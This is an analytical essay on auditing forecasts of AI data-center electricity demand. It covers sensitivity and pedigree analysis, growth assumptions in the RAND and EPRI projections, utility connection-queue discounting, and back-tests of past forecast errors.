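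Suppose the power could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 kilowatts, utilization from 0.5 to 0.8 and overhead from 1.1 to 1.5. Varying them one at a time gives totals between 24 and 46 TWh. Varying them together gives 17 TWh with all three at their lowest and 63 TWh with all at their highest. Saltelli and colleagues, borrowing from the writer Sam Savage, compare this to testing whether a scaffold of connected ladders is safe by shaking all the ladders at once. Totals near 17 or 63 TWh are unlikely, however. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the results average 35 TWh with a standard deviation of about 8.

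The sensitivity analysis attributes 47% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) to power per accelerator, 36% to utilization, 16% to overhead and the small remainder to their combined effects. On that basis the forecaster should spend most effort on power. Now suppose that chip makers publish their power ratings and operators publish their overhead, but only the operators know their utilization. An audit group might give these scores:

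| Input | Limitations | Plausibility | Choice space | Peers | Stakeholders | Interests | Average | Result if varied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 1 kW | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 24–41 TWh |
| Utilization, 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 28–46 TWh |
| Overhead, 1.3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 29–39 TWh |
| Accelerators, 5 million | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | About 7 TWh per million |

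Among the three inputs with ranges, utilization is now the weakest, because it matters nearly as much as power but is much less well supported. Its lowest score is for situational limitations, so better data would help, and a regulator could require operators to report their utilization.

The number of accelerators scores even lower, mostly on the socio-political criteria, and better data would help much less. The number in 2030 depends partly on decisions the forecast is supposed to inform, such as whether to exempt data centers from tax and whether to connect them before there are enough power plants. Building enough plants for 5 million accelerators makes it more likely that 5 million will be installed.

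The forecaster could treat the number as an uncertain input with a range of 2 to 8 million. The number would then account for 68% of the variance, and the forecaster would be reporting as uncertainty something the government can partly decide. Saltelli and colleagues recommend including scenarios as variables in a single analysis, so that no interaction between inputs goes unnoticed. That is good advice when the scenarios differ in things nobody controls, such as the weather, but if they differ in policy, assigning a probability to each option hides the choice from the people who have to make it.

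Running the policies separately is better. With the other inputs at their central values, 2 million accelerators would use about 14 TWh and 8 million about 55 TWh. The forecaster can report both, state which policies would lead to each, and leave the choice to the government. The remaining uncertainty in the number of accelerators, such as how many chips the factories can make, still needs a range.

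### Recent uses, limits and replies

The European Commission's 2021 guidelines on assessing the impact of policies recommend sensitivity auditing. The closest recent exercise in the AI field, though not called sensitivity auditing, is *Estimating data center water use*, in which Masanet (2026) scored 31 studies against 14 best practices. Design differences like those among American studies could by themselves change an estimate about 24-fold. Many studies were reasonably transparent overall but unclear about hydropower, where analysts must decide whether to attribute evaporation from reservoirs to the data centers. The scores indicate which studies to trust, but they rate each study as a whole, so pedigree scores would be better for identifying which number to fix.

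All these scores are opinions. Kloprogge and colleagues found that results could depend on who took part and on details of the procedure. PBL's *Strengths and limitations* adds that the method offers no clear way to handle wide disagreement among raters. PBL does show the disagreement, which an average would hide, in a diagram for each assumption. For each criterion, the area up to the lowest score is green, the area between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and the rest is red. Lo Piano and colleagues argue that the scores matter less than the discussion they prompt. If so, nobody should use pedigree scores to rank one forecast above another, because a different group might have reversed the order.

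Audits are also slow. Auditors can save time by running a sensitivity analysis first and scoring only the inputs that most affect the results, which may be few. In one Canadian model of land and water, 4 of 100 inputs accounted for most of the variation in the results. Sensitivity analysis requires access to the model, however, and it misses premises that are not inputs, such as "all load must be served".

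Evidence that audits lead to better decisions is thin. Kloprogge and colleagues tested whether their method could produce a list of weak links, and asked for more research on how much the list depends on the group that produces it. Lo Piano and colleagues drew largely on earlier critiques, many of them their own, so most of their cases were unlikely to come out well. In Belgium, experts and stakeholders examined an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident, found 30 assumptions and judged most of the critical steps questionable. Stakeholders largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. Whether rejecting it led to better decisions depends on what replaced it, since officials with no cost figure may in effect treat the cost as zero.

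Opponents of a policy can also use auditing to obstruct it. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that critics accused the US government of using demands for transparency to slow regulation. Lo Piano and colleagues answer that when both sides audit, each has to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. That works only if both sides can afford an audit, and a utility company usually employs more modelers than its customers.

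## Testing the premise that demand will grow exponentially

In the accelerator example, the number of chips had the weakest support of any input, and it mattered most once the forecaster gave it a range. Nobody can count the chips of 2030 yet, so many forecasters extend recent growth. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so small differences in that factor soon become large differences in the total. At 20% a year, 1 GW becomes 2.5 GW after five years, and at 70% it becomes 14 GW.

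An auditor can test an assumption of exponential growth with five questions:

1. What is the growth rate, and what exactly is growing?
2. Over what period did anyone measure it?
3. Which factors multiply together to produce it?
4. What else would have to keep growing for it to continue?
5. Does "demand" mean what customers wish for, what they have ordered, what suppliers can deliver, or what people actually use?

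### RAND's 327 gigawatts

In January 2025, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* at RAND. According to RAND's newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), the report estimates that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW of power capacity by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030.

RAND's original wording was conditional, starting with the title. RAND tied the 68 GW to continued exponential growth in the supply of AI chips. It also wrote that training could take up to 8 GW in a single place by 2030 "if current training compute scaling trends persist", in a sentence that TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes. The 327 GW is therefore a projection. The newsletter reduced the condition to the word "could", and TweakTown wrote that future data centers "will require untold amounts"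 of extra power.

Growth from 68 to 327 GW in three years is about 69% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. Nobody had measured that rate. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI, traces it to an earlier Epoch AI study of how fast factories could increase their output of AI chips, which gave a range of 30% to 100% a year, with 70% as the medium case. *Scaling Intelligence* notes that actual growth will also depend on demand.

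Starting from RAND's 68 GW in 2027, other rates lead to very different results:

| Growth a year after 2027 | AI capacity in 2030 | Where such a rate might come from |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 544 GW | Top of Epoch AI's range for chip production |
| 69% | 327 GW | RAND |
| 40% | 187 GW | Growth in the largest technology companies' planned spending in 2025 |
| 30% | 149 GW | Bottom of Epoch AI's range for chip production |
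| 20% | 118 GW | Slightly more than the 2025 growth in all data centers' electricity use |

Keepin reproduced IIASA's scenarios with a hand calculator, and simple arithmetic also roughly reproduces RAND's forecast. RAND put worldwide AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and expected about 10 GW more that year. If each year's addition is 70% larger than the last, the total reaches 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030. RAND may have calculated differently, but the match suggests that its forecast is mostly a chip-production rate converted into gigawatts.

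EPRI used the same 70% growth rate and got only 140 GW for 2030. It applied the rate to all installed capacity, while the hand calculation applies it to each year's new chips, and it counted five years of growth instead of six. "Growing 70% a year" can mean different things, so the first question is what is growing.

Spending would have to keep growing too. EPRI estimates that the $371 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025 could buy about 10 GW, and expects the power drawn per dollar to stay about the same. At that ratio, RAND's path, which adds 259 GW in three years, would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year. This isn't absurd given how fast spending is rising. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. But to reach $3.2 trillion, it would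 then have to grow by about two-thirds a year until 2029.

RAND's "demand" figure is an estimate of supply. That may be a reasonable substitute during a shortage, when factories sell every chip they make. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes such a shortage, in which chip production limits new computing capacity. In that case the projection depends on whether factories can expand 70% a year. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last through at least the end of 2027, which could make the projection too high. It would also be too high if buyers lost interest first, because supply would then exceed demand.

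### Splitting growth into computing, efficiency and time

EPRI and Epoch AI projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, or nearly 60% a year. They also forecast the power needed for the largest single training run, and there they took the trend apart. Developers train a model by performing an enormous number of calculations, which the industry calls "compute". The power a run needs depends on how many calculations it takes, how many the chips can do per unit of energy, and how long the run lasts. So

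growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

Compute used to train the leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and training runs have become about 26% longer. Dividing 4 by 1.4 × 1.26 gives 2.27, so the power needed slightly more than doubles each year. Looking at power directly gives a similar growth rate.

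The forecast to 2030 assumes that compute will grow 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 33% to 52%, and duration only 10% to 20%. Power then grows between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and the largest training run rises from about 0.1 GW in early 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. Most of the acceleration comes from the assumption that duration will grow slowly. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a company that trains for too long risks finishing behind a rival that started later with better chips.

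The formula's weak point, as EPRI itself says, is that it holds compute fixed while the other factors change. Developers who cannot make runs longer may build bigger clusters of chips or settle for less compute. If chips become more efficient, developers may save power or use the saved power for larger models.

Epoch AI introduced the paper on its website by asking how high power demands could go "if trends continue", and concluded that the largest runs in 2030 "will likely draw" 4 to 16 GW. The paper defends this as a forecast, calling continued compute growth its best guess. It also acknowledges that the trend must slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", because doubling every year means growing a thousandfold in a decade.

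For total US capacity, EPRI compared four methods and called the results "broadly similar", although they range from 30 to 70 GW. The growth rates listed beside them range from 5% to 70%, but they do not all measure the same thing. The 5% is a forecast of growth in yearly spending, and a sceptic who quoted it as growth in AI's power use would be badly wrong. Since a year's spending already buys about as much capacity as existed in 2025, capacity would grow sixfold by 2030, or about 43% a year, even if spending barely grew.

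The highest of the four results uses the chip-production rate that RAND had borrowed from Epoch AI, so Epoch AI's own estimate was used to support its paper. All four are also based on the assumption that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. EPRI's evidence on that share ranges from 45% (of electricity use in all data centers) to 75% (of the computing power in a dataset of large AI clusters).

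*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030 if power requirements keep doubling every year. Pilz et al. think 2 GW in 2028 is probably feasible, but expect that 9 GW at one site, the output of nine nuclear reactors, would face severe permitting and equipment problems. Companies could avoid some of these problems by training one model across several sites.

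### Counting servers, and linking AI to income

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimates data center electricity use by multiplying the number of servers by the power each one draws, then adding cooling and other overhead. In 2024 it projected that data centers would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity in 2028. Its June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), put actual use in 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7%, at the low end of its earlier projections. The update still projects steep growth, to 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

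The growth assumption is in the calculation's inputs, not in an explicit growth curve. The server numbers come from market analysts, who forecast shipments through 2029, and the laboratory extended their growth rates to 2030. The analysts had recently cut their forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecast of sales revenue, because they now expect fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Customers place orders six months to two years ahead, and the forecasts are least certain beyond that period.

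Smith and colleagues varied how long AI chips last, how much power idle servers draw and how many chips are shipped, but their lowest case has only 15% fewer chips. They left out technological breakthroughs, changes in the market, new regulation and power shortages, because quantifying them "would require speculation that goes beyond available data". That is a sensible rule for a technical team, but chip shipments in 2029 are also beyond available data, so they excluded speculation only when it departed from the trend.

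The same forecast can also produce two different figures for "demand". Spread over the year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of the grid connection they ask for, so Smith and colleagues calculate that the same facilities would request 148 GW. They warn that the requested capacity need not equal the power plants a country must add. Someone who calls 148 GW "demand" has doubled the number without changing the forecast. (What utilities should make of such requests is a problem of its own.)

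*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) includes AI in a model of the whole US economy and its energy system to 2050. It calculates AI's electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing by the energy per computation. The amount of computing depends mainly on income, through an "income elasticity". An elasticity of 2.5 means that when income rises 1%, people want 2.5% more AI computing. If energy per computation never improves, AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, which is growth of only about 3.5% a year. Growth is this slow because demand tied to income cannot keep growing 70% a year unless income grows extraordinarily fast.

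With an income elasticity of 3.5, mid-century electricity use could be about 150% higher than in the baseline. Varying how strongly customers react to price changed electricity use by no more than 5%. If chip performance doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, efficiency gains outpace demand growth for a long time. With slower improvement, the demand growth from rising income overtakes those gains sooner.

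Kim and colleagues present these as conditions rather than a forecast, but some of their choices lean toward growth. The studies of comparable services they cite support an elasticity of 1.6 to 2.0, yet their central value is 2.5 and their highest is 3.5. They also kept the fast-efficiency result only as a stress test, calling it "implausibly low." It may well be implausible, but they did not treat the high case the same way.

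### What data centers have used so far

The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Global electricity use grew 3% over the same year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while consumption by data centers built mainly for AI grew 50%. In the United States, *AI for AI* (2026) puts data-center use at 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, or growth of about 15% a year. These totals are partly modeled. Berkeley Lab lowered its figures for recent years, mainly because analysts had lowered their estimates of chip shipments.

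The IEA projects that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption by AI-focused centers tripling, or growing 25% a year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency put the total at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments follow their stated policies. RAND's 327 GW of AI capacity, running at 70%, would use about 2,000 TWh a year, twice what the IEA expects from all data centers.

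The IEA's own account of AI use shows why either could be wrong. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or having an AI system work through a long task on its own can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

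### Two forecasts that missed

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital and internet economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and others at Berkeley Lab found that their estimate of the internet's existing electricity use was about eight times too high. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026), data centers used 1.9% of US electricity in 2018, almost a decade after the forecast period ended. That share excludes computers in homes and offices, but they could not have come close to making up the difference. An auditor should check a forecast's starting level as well as its growth rate, because an error in the starting level carries through every later year.

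Berkeley Lab made the opposite mistake in 2016. It estimated that US data centers had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and would use only about 73 TWh in 2020. Recent trends supported this estimate. Operators were moving work into large, efficient facilities, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, better efficiency had offset most of the growth in computing. But use had already reached 76 TWh by 2018, and by 2023 it was 176 TWh, largely because of AI. The 2016 forecast didn't cover 2023, so the larger error was made by anyone who assumed that its flat trend would continue.

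Both forecasts extended a trend that the forecasters believed was already under way, growth in one case and efficiency gains in the other. Koomey, whose side won the first argument, remains wary of alarming headlines. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) responds to reports of "explosive" growth with a guide based on empirical data. Koomey's being right about one exaggerated forecast is some reason to listen to him, but it does not settle whether the next forecast is exaggerated.

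### The case for extending the trend

The best argument for extrapolation is that it leaves the forecaster fewer choices. Anyone who predicts a slowdown has to guess when and why it will happen, which gives their hopes and fears more influence on the forecast. A trend reflects thousands of decisions by people with money at stake.

The trend in training compute has also continued despite several good reasons to expect it to end, including the change in leading models from image recognition to language. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some American models with about a tenth of the compute. Many people expected spending to fall, but every large US cloud company then announced a substantial increase. EPRI adds that companies have already planned data centers of 1 GW or more, so forecasts for the next few years don't depend only on extrapolating the trend. More recently, the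 IEA's satellite tracking found that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

This is a strong case for the next year or two, when companies have placed the orders and begun construction. It is much weaker for 2030, partly because "the trend" is not one thing:

| What grew | Recent growth a year | After five more years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
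| Electricity use, all data centers worldwide | 17% | 2.2 times as much |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centers | 50% | 7.6 times |
| Power of installed Nvidia AI chips | 64% | 12 times |
| Capacity of data centers designed for AI | More than 100% | At least 32 times |
| Power of the largest training runs | 120% | 52 times |

These are all reasonable readings of the record, but a forecaster still has to choose which one to extend and which period to take the growth rate from. EPRI reports that compute for the leading models grew 6.7-fold a year before 2018 and 4.2-fold a year afterward. Extending the earlier rate from 2018 would have overestimated compute in 2025 by a factor of about 26. Extrapolation can therefore be the best available guess without being neutral, and the forecaster should publish results for more than one series and more than one period.

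### When a trend becomes a duty

The assumption that a trend will continue is empirical, even when it is a bad one. It becomes normative when people treat the projected demand as something the country must meet, and expect anyone who proposes efficiency, higher prices or deliberate restraint to justify departing from it.

In January 2025, RAND projected that AI could need 327 GW of power. In March, the three researchers who made that projection joined two colleagues in advising the government on its AI plan. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) recommended ways to expand energy capacity, which it called "key to accelerating AI progress and maintaining U.S. competitiveness". It stated that goal openly, so the premise was not hidden there. Accelerating AI is a reason to build power plants, but the January calculation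 contained no such reason. A reader who sees only "AI could need 327 GW" may think that the number alone justifies construction.

A later summary, RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), starts from rising demand and looks for the "barriers" that limit supply, such as permitting delays and too few transmission lines. This approach is useful to a government that has decided to expand, but "barriers" is a loaded word for one that has not, because some permits exist to protect people who live near a plant. CNAS also starts from exponentially growing demand, but concludes that scarcity gives the United States more reason to put every chip to its highest-value use. The same argument could apply to electricity if power is scarce.

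An auditor can test for this by running a forecaster's formula in reverse. EPRI takes the growth of compute as given and calculates the power. Suppose a government instead decides that the power for the largest training run may grow only 50% a year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year and runs getting 20% longer, compute can still grow 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 2.5-fold a year. After five years it would be about 100 times as large, against about 1,300 times at EPRI's rate of 4.2. The largest run would need about 0.8 GW in 2030 instead of 4 to 16 GW. Whether the lost compute matters more than the saved power is a question of value, and it doesn't come up when the calculation starts from compute growth.

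Sceptics can also turn a forecast of flat demand into a claim about what utilities should do. If they argue that efficiency has always caught up with demand, and that utilities should therefore build nothing until AI companies prove otherwise, they have made low growth the default and put the burden of proof on new customers.

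## Checking electricity demand forecasts against what gets built

Utility planners keep a list of customers who have asked for power, which is evidence that a national trend line leaves out. A developer who wants to open a data center applies to the local utility for a connection, specifying its size and date, and planners build their forecast from these applications. Applying costs little, so the list can grow far larger than what developers will build. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that in May 2026 Georgia Power's list of possible large customers for 2032 exceeded 68 GW, about four times the highest load its whole system had ever served. More than 60 GW of that was still in early review, with no binding commitment from the developers. Before 2021 the company had connected only about 0.1 GW of such customers a year.

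### From a connection request to a forecast

Planners can turn each request into expected load by multiplying three numbers:

expected load = size of request × share of it the site will draw × chance that the site opens

If a developer requests 300 MW for a data center that has a one-in-three chance of opening and would draw two-thirds of that power, the request adds about 67 MW to the forecast. Planners then choose a start date and phase in the load over several years, because data centers fill up gradually.

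Leaving out the second number inflates the forecast even if every project opens, since data centers rarely draw all the power they ask for. Leaving out the third means counting projects that will never be built, including duplicates. Suppose a developer plans one 500 MW data center and asks five utilities for a connection. The utilities cannot see each other's lists, so together they count 2,500 MW. If each gives the request a one-in-five chance, their forecasts add up to the correct 500 MW. Discounting can therefore correct the national total, but it doesn't show which utility will get the data center. Each plans for 100 MW, but one will have to serve 500 MW and the other four nothing.

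*Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report by the consultancy London Economics International for an environmental law group, collects evidence of such duplication. In it, a manager at the grid operator PJM describes companies pitching the same data centers in different places, and a former Google engineering director puts requests at five to ten times the number of data centers under construction. A former Texas utility commissioner explains that developers buy many places in line because each place costs less than the chance of using it is worth. Developers also sign a contract only after the utility has told them the price and the date, so many of the projects in a forecast have little money behind them.

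### Discounts in Texas, California and Ohio

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, based its discounts on past projects. It found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centers reached only about half of the load they had requested. Its 2025 adjusted forecast therefore delays contracted projects by 180 days and counts 50% of the requested load. RMI reports that the resulting forecast for 2030 includes 37% of all the load customers had requested. An auditor should ask why ERCOT used a shorter delay than it had measured, though a difference of about 40 days has little effect on a forecast for 2030.

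California publishes its discounts in California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026). By December 2025 utilities had received requests for 23,278 MW. The Commission assumes that each site will draw at most 67% of its request, then applies one of two sets of probabilities, depending on what the forecast is for:

| Status of the request | Size | Chance in the statewide planning forecast | Chance in the local reliability forecast |
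|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | 9,587 MW | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% | 10% |
| **Expected new load by 2040** | | **4,855 MW** | **7,381 MW** |

Readers can reproduce both totals by counting every request to one utility, Silicon Valley Power, as certain to be built. The Commission makes this exception because new applicants there quickly replace those who drop out.

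The two totals differ by 2,526 MW, though the evidence behind them is the same. A project with a signed agreement cannot have both a 70% and a 100% chance of opening. The Commission uses the higher figures to plan local lines because it wants those lines to be big enough if more projects go ahead, so part of the "confidence" is a safety margin. It says this openly, so a reader can remove the margin. But giving one set of probabilities and listing the margin separately would be clearer, and would show how much worse the Commission thinks a shortage is than an idle line. The 67% includes a smaller margin of the same kind, since it is the top of the range that Silicon Valley Power has observed.

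A new tariff in Ohio led developers to reduce their own requests for power. State regulators approved the tariff, which sets the terms on which the utility AEP Ohio sells power to data centers, in 2025. Developers must now show that they can pay, cover the cost of the connection study and pay a fee if they break the contract. They had requested 30 GW before the tariff, and afterward they signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract. The utility's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third. Indiana Michigan Power's forecast fell by about half after a similar settlement.

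RMI treats the drop as speculative projects leaving the queue, and much of it probably was. But some of the missing projects may have been real and moved to a state with easier terms. In that case, Ohio's forecast improved while another state's load rose. A tariff measures how much power developers want at a given price and level of risk, and regulators choose both.

PJM now combines the two approaches. It counts projects due within three years only if they have a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a commitment to build. It discounts later projects that have not reached milestones such as control of the site.

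### How to back-test a forecast

Discounts are forecasts too, so somebody has to check them against what happened. In a back-test, an auditor collects old forecasts made the same number of years ahead, subtracts the actual figure from each, and averages the results. The average with plus and minus signs shows bias, a tendency to err in one direction. The average without the signs shows the typical size of a miss. Suppose Eastmark's planners left this record:

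| Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2015 | 10.4 GW | 9.2 GW | +1.2 GW |
| 2012 | 2017 | 10.1 GW | 9.1 GW | +1.0 GW |
| 2014 | 2019 | 9.8 GW | 9.2 GW | +0.6 GW |
| 2016 | 2021 | 9.2 GW | 9.3 GW | −0.1 GW |
| 2021 | 2026 | 9.3 GW | 10.0 GW | −0.7 GW |

The planners overestimated demand while load was flat and underestimated it once data centers arrived. Their average error is +0.4 GW and their typical miss is 0.7 GW, so they look biased toward high forecasts overall. An auditor who subtracted 0.4 GW from the 2021 forecast to correct for this would have made it worse.

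Georgia Power's real record changed in a similar way. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, a 2026 conference paper for the energy-efficiency group ACEEE, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues plot the peak forecasts the company filed with federal regulators against the peaks that followed. The forecasts from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Those from 2017 through the pandemic were much closer to the actual load, and the 2023 forecast climbs steeply again. Manickaraj and colleagues write that Southeastern utilities have consistently overestimated since 2007, but their own second chart does not support this for Georgia Power. They also give no average error with their charts, so readers can see that the early forecasts were too high but not by how much.

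Ten forecasts in a row that were too high are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasts cover overlapping years. If growth slowed once and the planners were late to notice, every forecast in the series would be too high for the same reason. The early record concerns homes, shops and factories, so it is some evidence of the company's forecasting habits but little evidence of whether 68 GW of data-center inquiries will turn into load.

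The political scientist William Ascher called reliance on outdated core assumptions "assumption drag", and found it behind some of the worst errors in forecasting. The 7% growth rate behind Washington State's unfinished reactors is an example. It matched past growth when forecasters adopted it. At that rate, demand doubles in about ten years. If growth then falls to 3%, a ten-year forecast at the old rate will be about 46% too high. Reactors take so long to build that an agency can be well into construction before the error is obvious, and by then the people who started the project have a reason to keep believing the forecast.

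An auditor can look for assumption drag by drawing successive forecasts on one chart and checking whether each new line starts from the latest actual load but climbs at the same rate as the line before. The same check would also identify planners who kept extending a flat trend, like Berkeley Lab's 2016 trend.

### Who gains from each kind of error

Once auditors know whether a forecast was too high or too low, they can ask who benefited. The consultancy E3 (2025) weighs the higher bills from overbuilding against the business lost in a shortage, and these losses fall on different people.

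In much of the United States, a utility that owns its power plants can charge its customers for the cost of a prudent investment, plus a profit, so it earns more by building more. London Economics concludes that such a utility has little reason to doubt its applicants for power. Regulators can refuse to let it recover the cost of an imprudent investment, which restrains it somewhat. Developers also gain from a high forecast, because it makes power more likely to be available if they decide to use it. Grid planners have a less selfish reason to favor high forecasts, since people notice a blackout more than a slightly higher bill.

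Low forecasts can be useful too, both to groups that oppose gas plants and to customers who would rather pay less now and risk a shortage later. In an August 2026 talk, Koomey quoted James Burke, the head of the power company Vistra, as saying that connection queues might be overstated three to five times. Burke knows the business, but Vistra owns existing plants, which earn more when few new ones open.

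A profit motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. Georgia Power could profit from building throughout the period Manickaraj and colleagues cover, including the years when its forecasts were close.

### The evidence that forecasts are too high

Between 2022 and 2025, US utilities raised their combined forecast of five-year growth in peak load from 24 GW to 166 GW, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Data centers account for about 90 GW of that. Grid Strategies thinks the data-center part is about 25 GW too high, which would still leave far more growth than utilities forecast in 2022.

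London Economics compared forecasts of US data-center electricity demand with the supply of chips. It added up the forecasts for regions with 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case wherever there was a choice, and got 57 GW of growth from 2025 through 2030. It then estimated that chip factories worldwide could supply enough AI chips for 63 GW over the same years. The United States would have to take more than 90% of those chips, but it accounts for a little under half of chip demand today, so London Economics judged the forecasts not credible.

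The idea is sound, but the result depends on chip output growing 10.7% a year. London Economics considered this generous because the industry had grown 6.1% a year over the previous decade. RAND's forecast used about 70% for AI chips, and the lowest rate in the study behind it was 30%. The estimate of 63 GW over six years averages 10.5 GW a year for the entire world, but the United States alone added about 13 GW of data-center capacity in the year to July 2025, according to *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for the Texas grid operator. Some of the new American buildings are used for other work or are still partly empty, but the chip test no longer supports London Economics' conclusion. The firm's evidence about duplicate requests is unaffected.

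Manickaraj and colleagues estimate that utilities in the Southeast expect 14.3 GW of data centers by 2031. To test that figure, they ran 100,000 simulations, each starting from 4.3 GW in 2025 and drawing growth rates at random from 15 published forecasts. Only 218 simulations exceeded 14.3 GW, which they report as a likelihood of about 1 in 500.

That figure is the share of trials, though, and it depends heavily on the starting load. Growing from 4.3 to 14.3 GW in six years requires 22% a year, and only two of the 15 forecasts have a rate that high, even before 2030. Utility filings suggest that the region may have started with as much as 6.7 GW. Adding the same 10 GW to that requires only 16% a year, which five of the forecasts exceed until 2030. The forecasts also cover the country or the world, and one region can grow much faster than either. The simulation shows that the utilities expect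 more growth than most published forecasts imply, but it cannot show that the utilities are wrong.

Koomey and four co-authors make the broadest critique in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026), a guide for regulators published jointly with GridLab. They accept that data center load is growing, from about 2% of US electricity in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. But they object that nobody knows how much computing people will want or how efficient it will become, that duplicate requests may inflate the forecasts, and that analysts have overestimated the power use of information technology for decades. They ask regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

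In his August talk, Koomey also checked the forecasts against national electricity use. US electricity use did not grow from 2018 to 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The utilities' 166 GW forecast implies that peak load will grow about 4% a year. The gap is a reason for caution, but energy and peak load can grow at different rates, and data centers ordered in 2025 had not yet opened. Koomey expects today's conventional forecasts to end up at the high end of the range. He also said that nobody has any idea how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now, which is equally a reason to doubt confident low forecasts.

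### The evidence that forecasts are too low

The research firm BloombergNEF has kept raising its forecast of US data-center demand in 2035. In April 2025 it expected roughly 78 GW, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. In December 2025 it raised the forecast to 106 GW, still below the estimates of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). In July 2026 it raised the forecast to 194 GW, with 118 GW expected by 2030.

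BloombergNEF also checked its own forecast against what was built and found that it had been too low. Utility Dive reports that installed capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% above the forecast. In Texas, BloombergNEF had expected 7.4 GW, and the actual figure was 8.9 GW. The comparison covers only one forecaster and one year, but it uses capacity in existing buildings, so duplicate requests cannot explain the gap.

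The jump to 194 GW is weaker evidence. BloombergNEF attributes it largely to a longer list of projects, including more than 70 of at least 1 GW each, and the critics distrust such lists. The firm tries to include only projects it thinks likely to go ahead. It also made a second forecast from expected deliveries of AI chips, which was 42 GW higher for 2030. A year earlier, London Economics had used chips to argue that the forecasts were too high.

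Meanwhile PJM, which has more data centers than any other US region, cut its forecast of the 2027 summer peak from about 164 GW to 160 GW. PJM's stricter rules for counting near-term projects may partly explain the cut. The two revisions are compatible, since they cover different years and PJM's figure includes all kinds of load. JP Morgan found in May 2026 that more than 60% of the data-center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction, though those projects could still be built later.

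In their Texas study, Rosenberg and colleagues checked a sample of projects against permits, satellite images and interviews with developers, and estimated that the region would have 35.8 GW of installed capacity in 2027. Their low case is 19.4 GW, mainly because it assumes that projects start one or two years later. The cases converge by 2030, so most of the uncertainty about 2027 is about when the buildings will open. A back-test that compares one year's forecast with that year's load would count a delay as an overestimate, so the auditor should also check how long the load took to reach the forecast level.

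Installed capacity also differs from load. In the same study, 54 Texas data centers used on average 20% of their approved connection during their first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by 2,000 days. Comparing BloombergNEF's gigawatts of capacity with a utility's gigawatts of peak load will therefore show a discrepancy even if neither forecast is wrong.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, forecasts that data centers' electricity use worldwide will quadruple by 2035 and reach 7% of global consumption. It lists financial commitments from applicants among the policies that could speed up grid connections.

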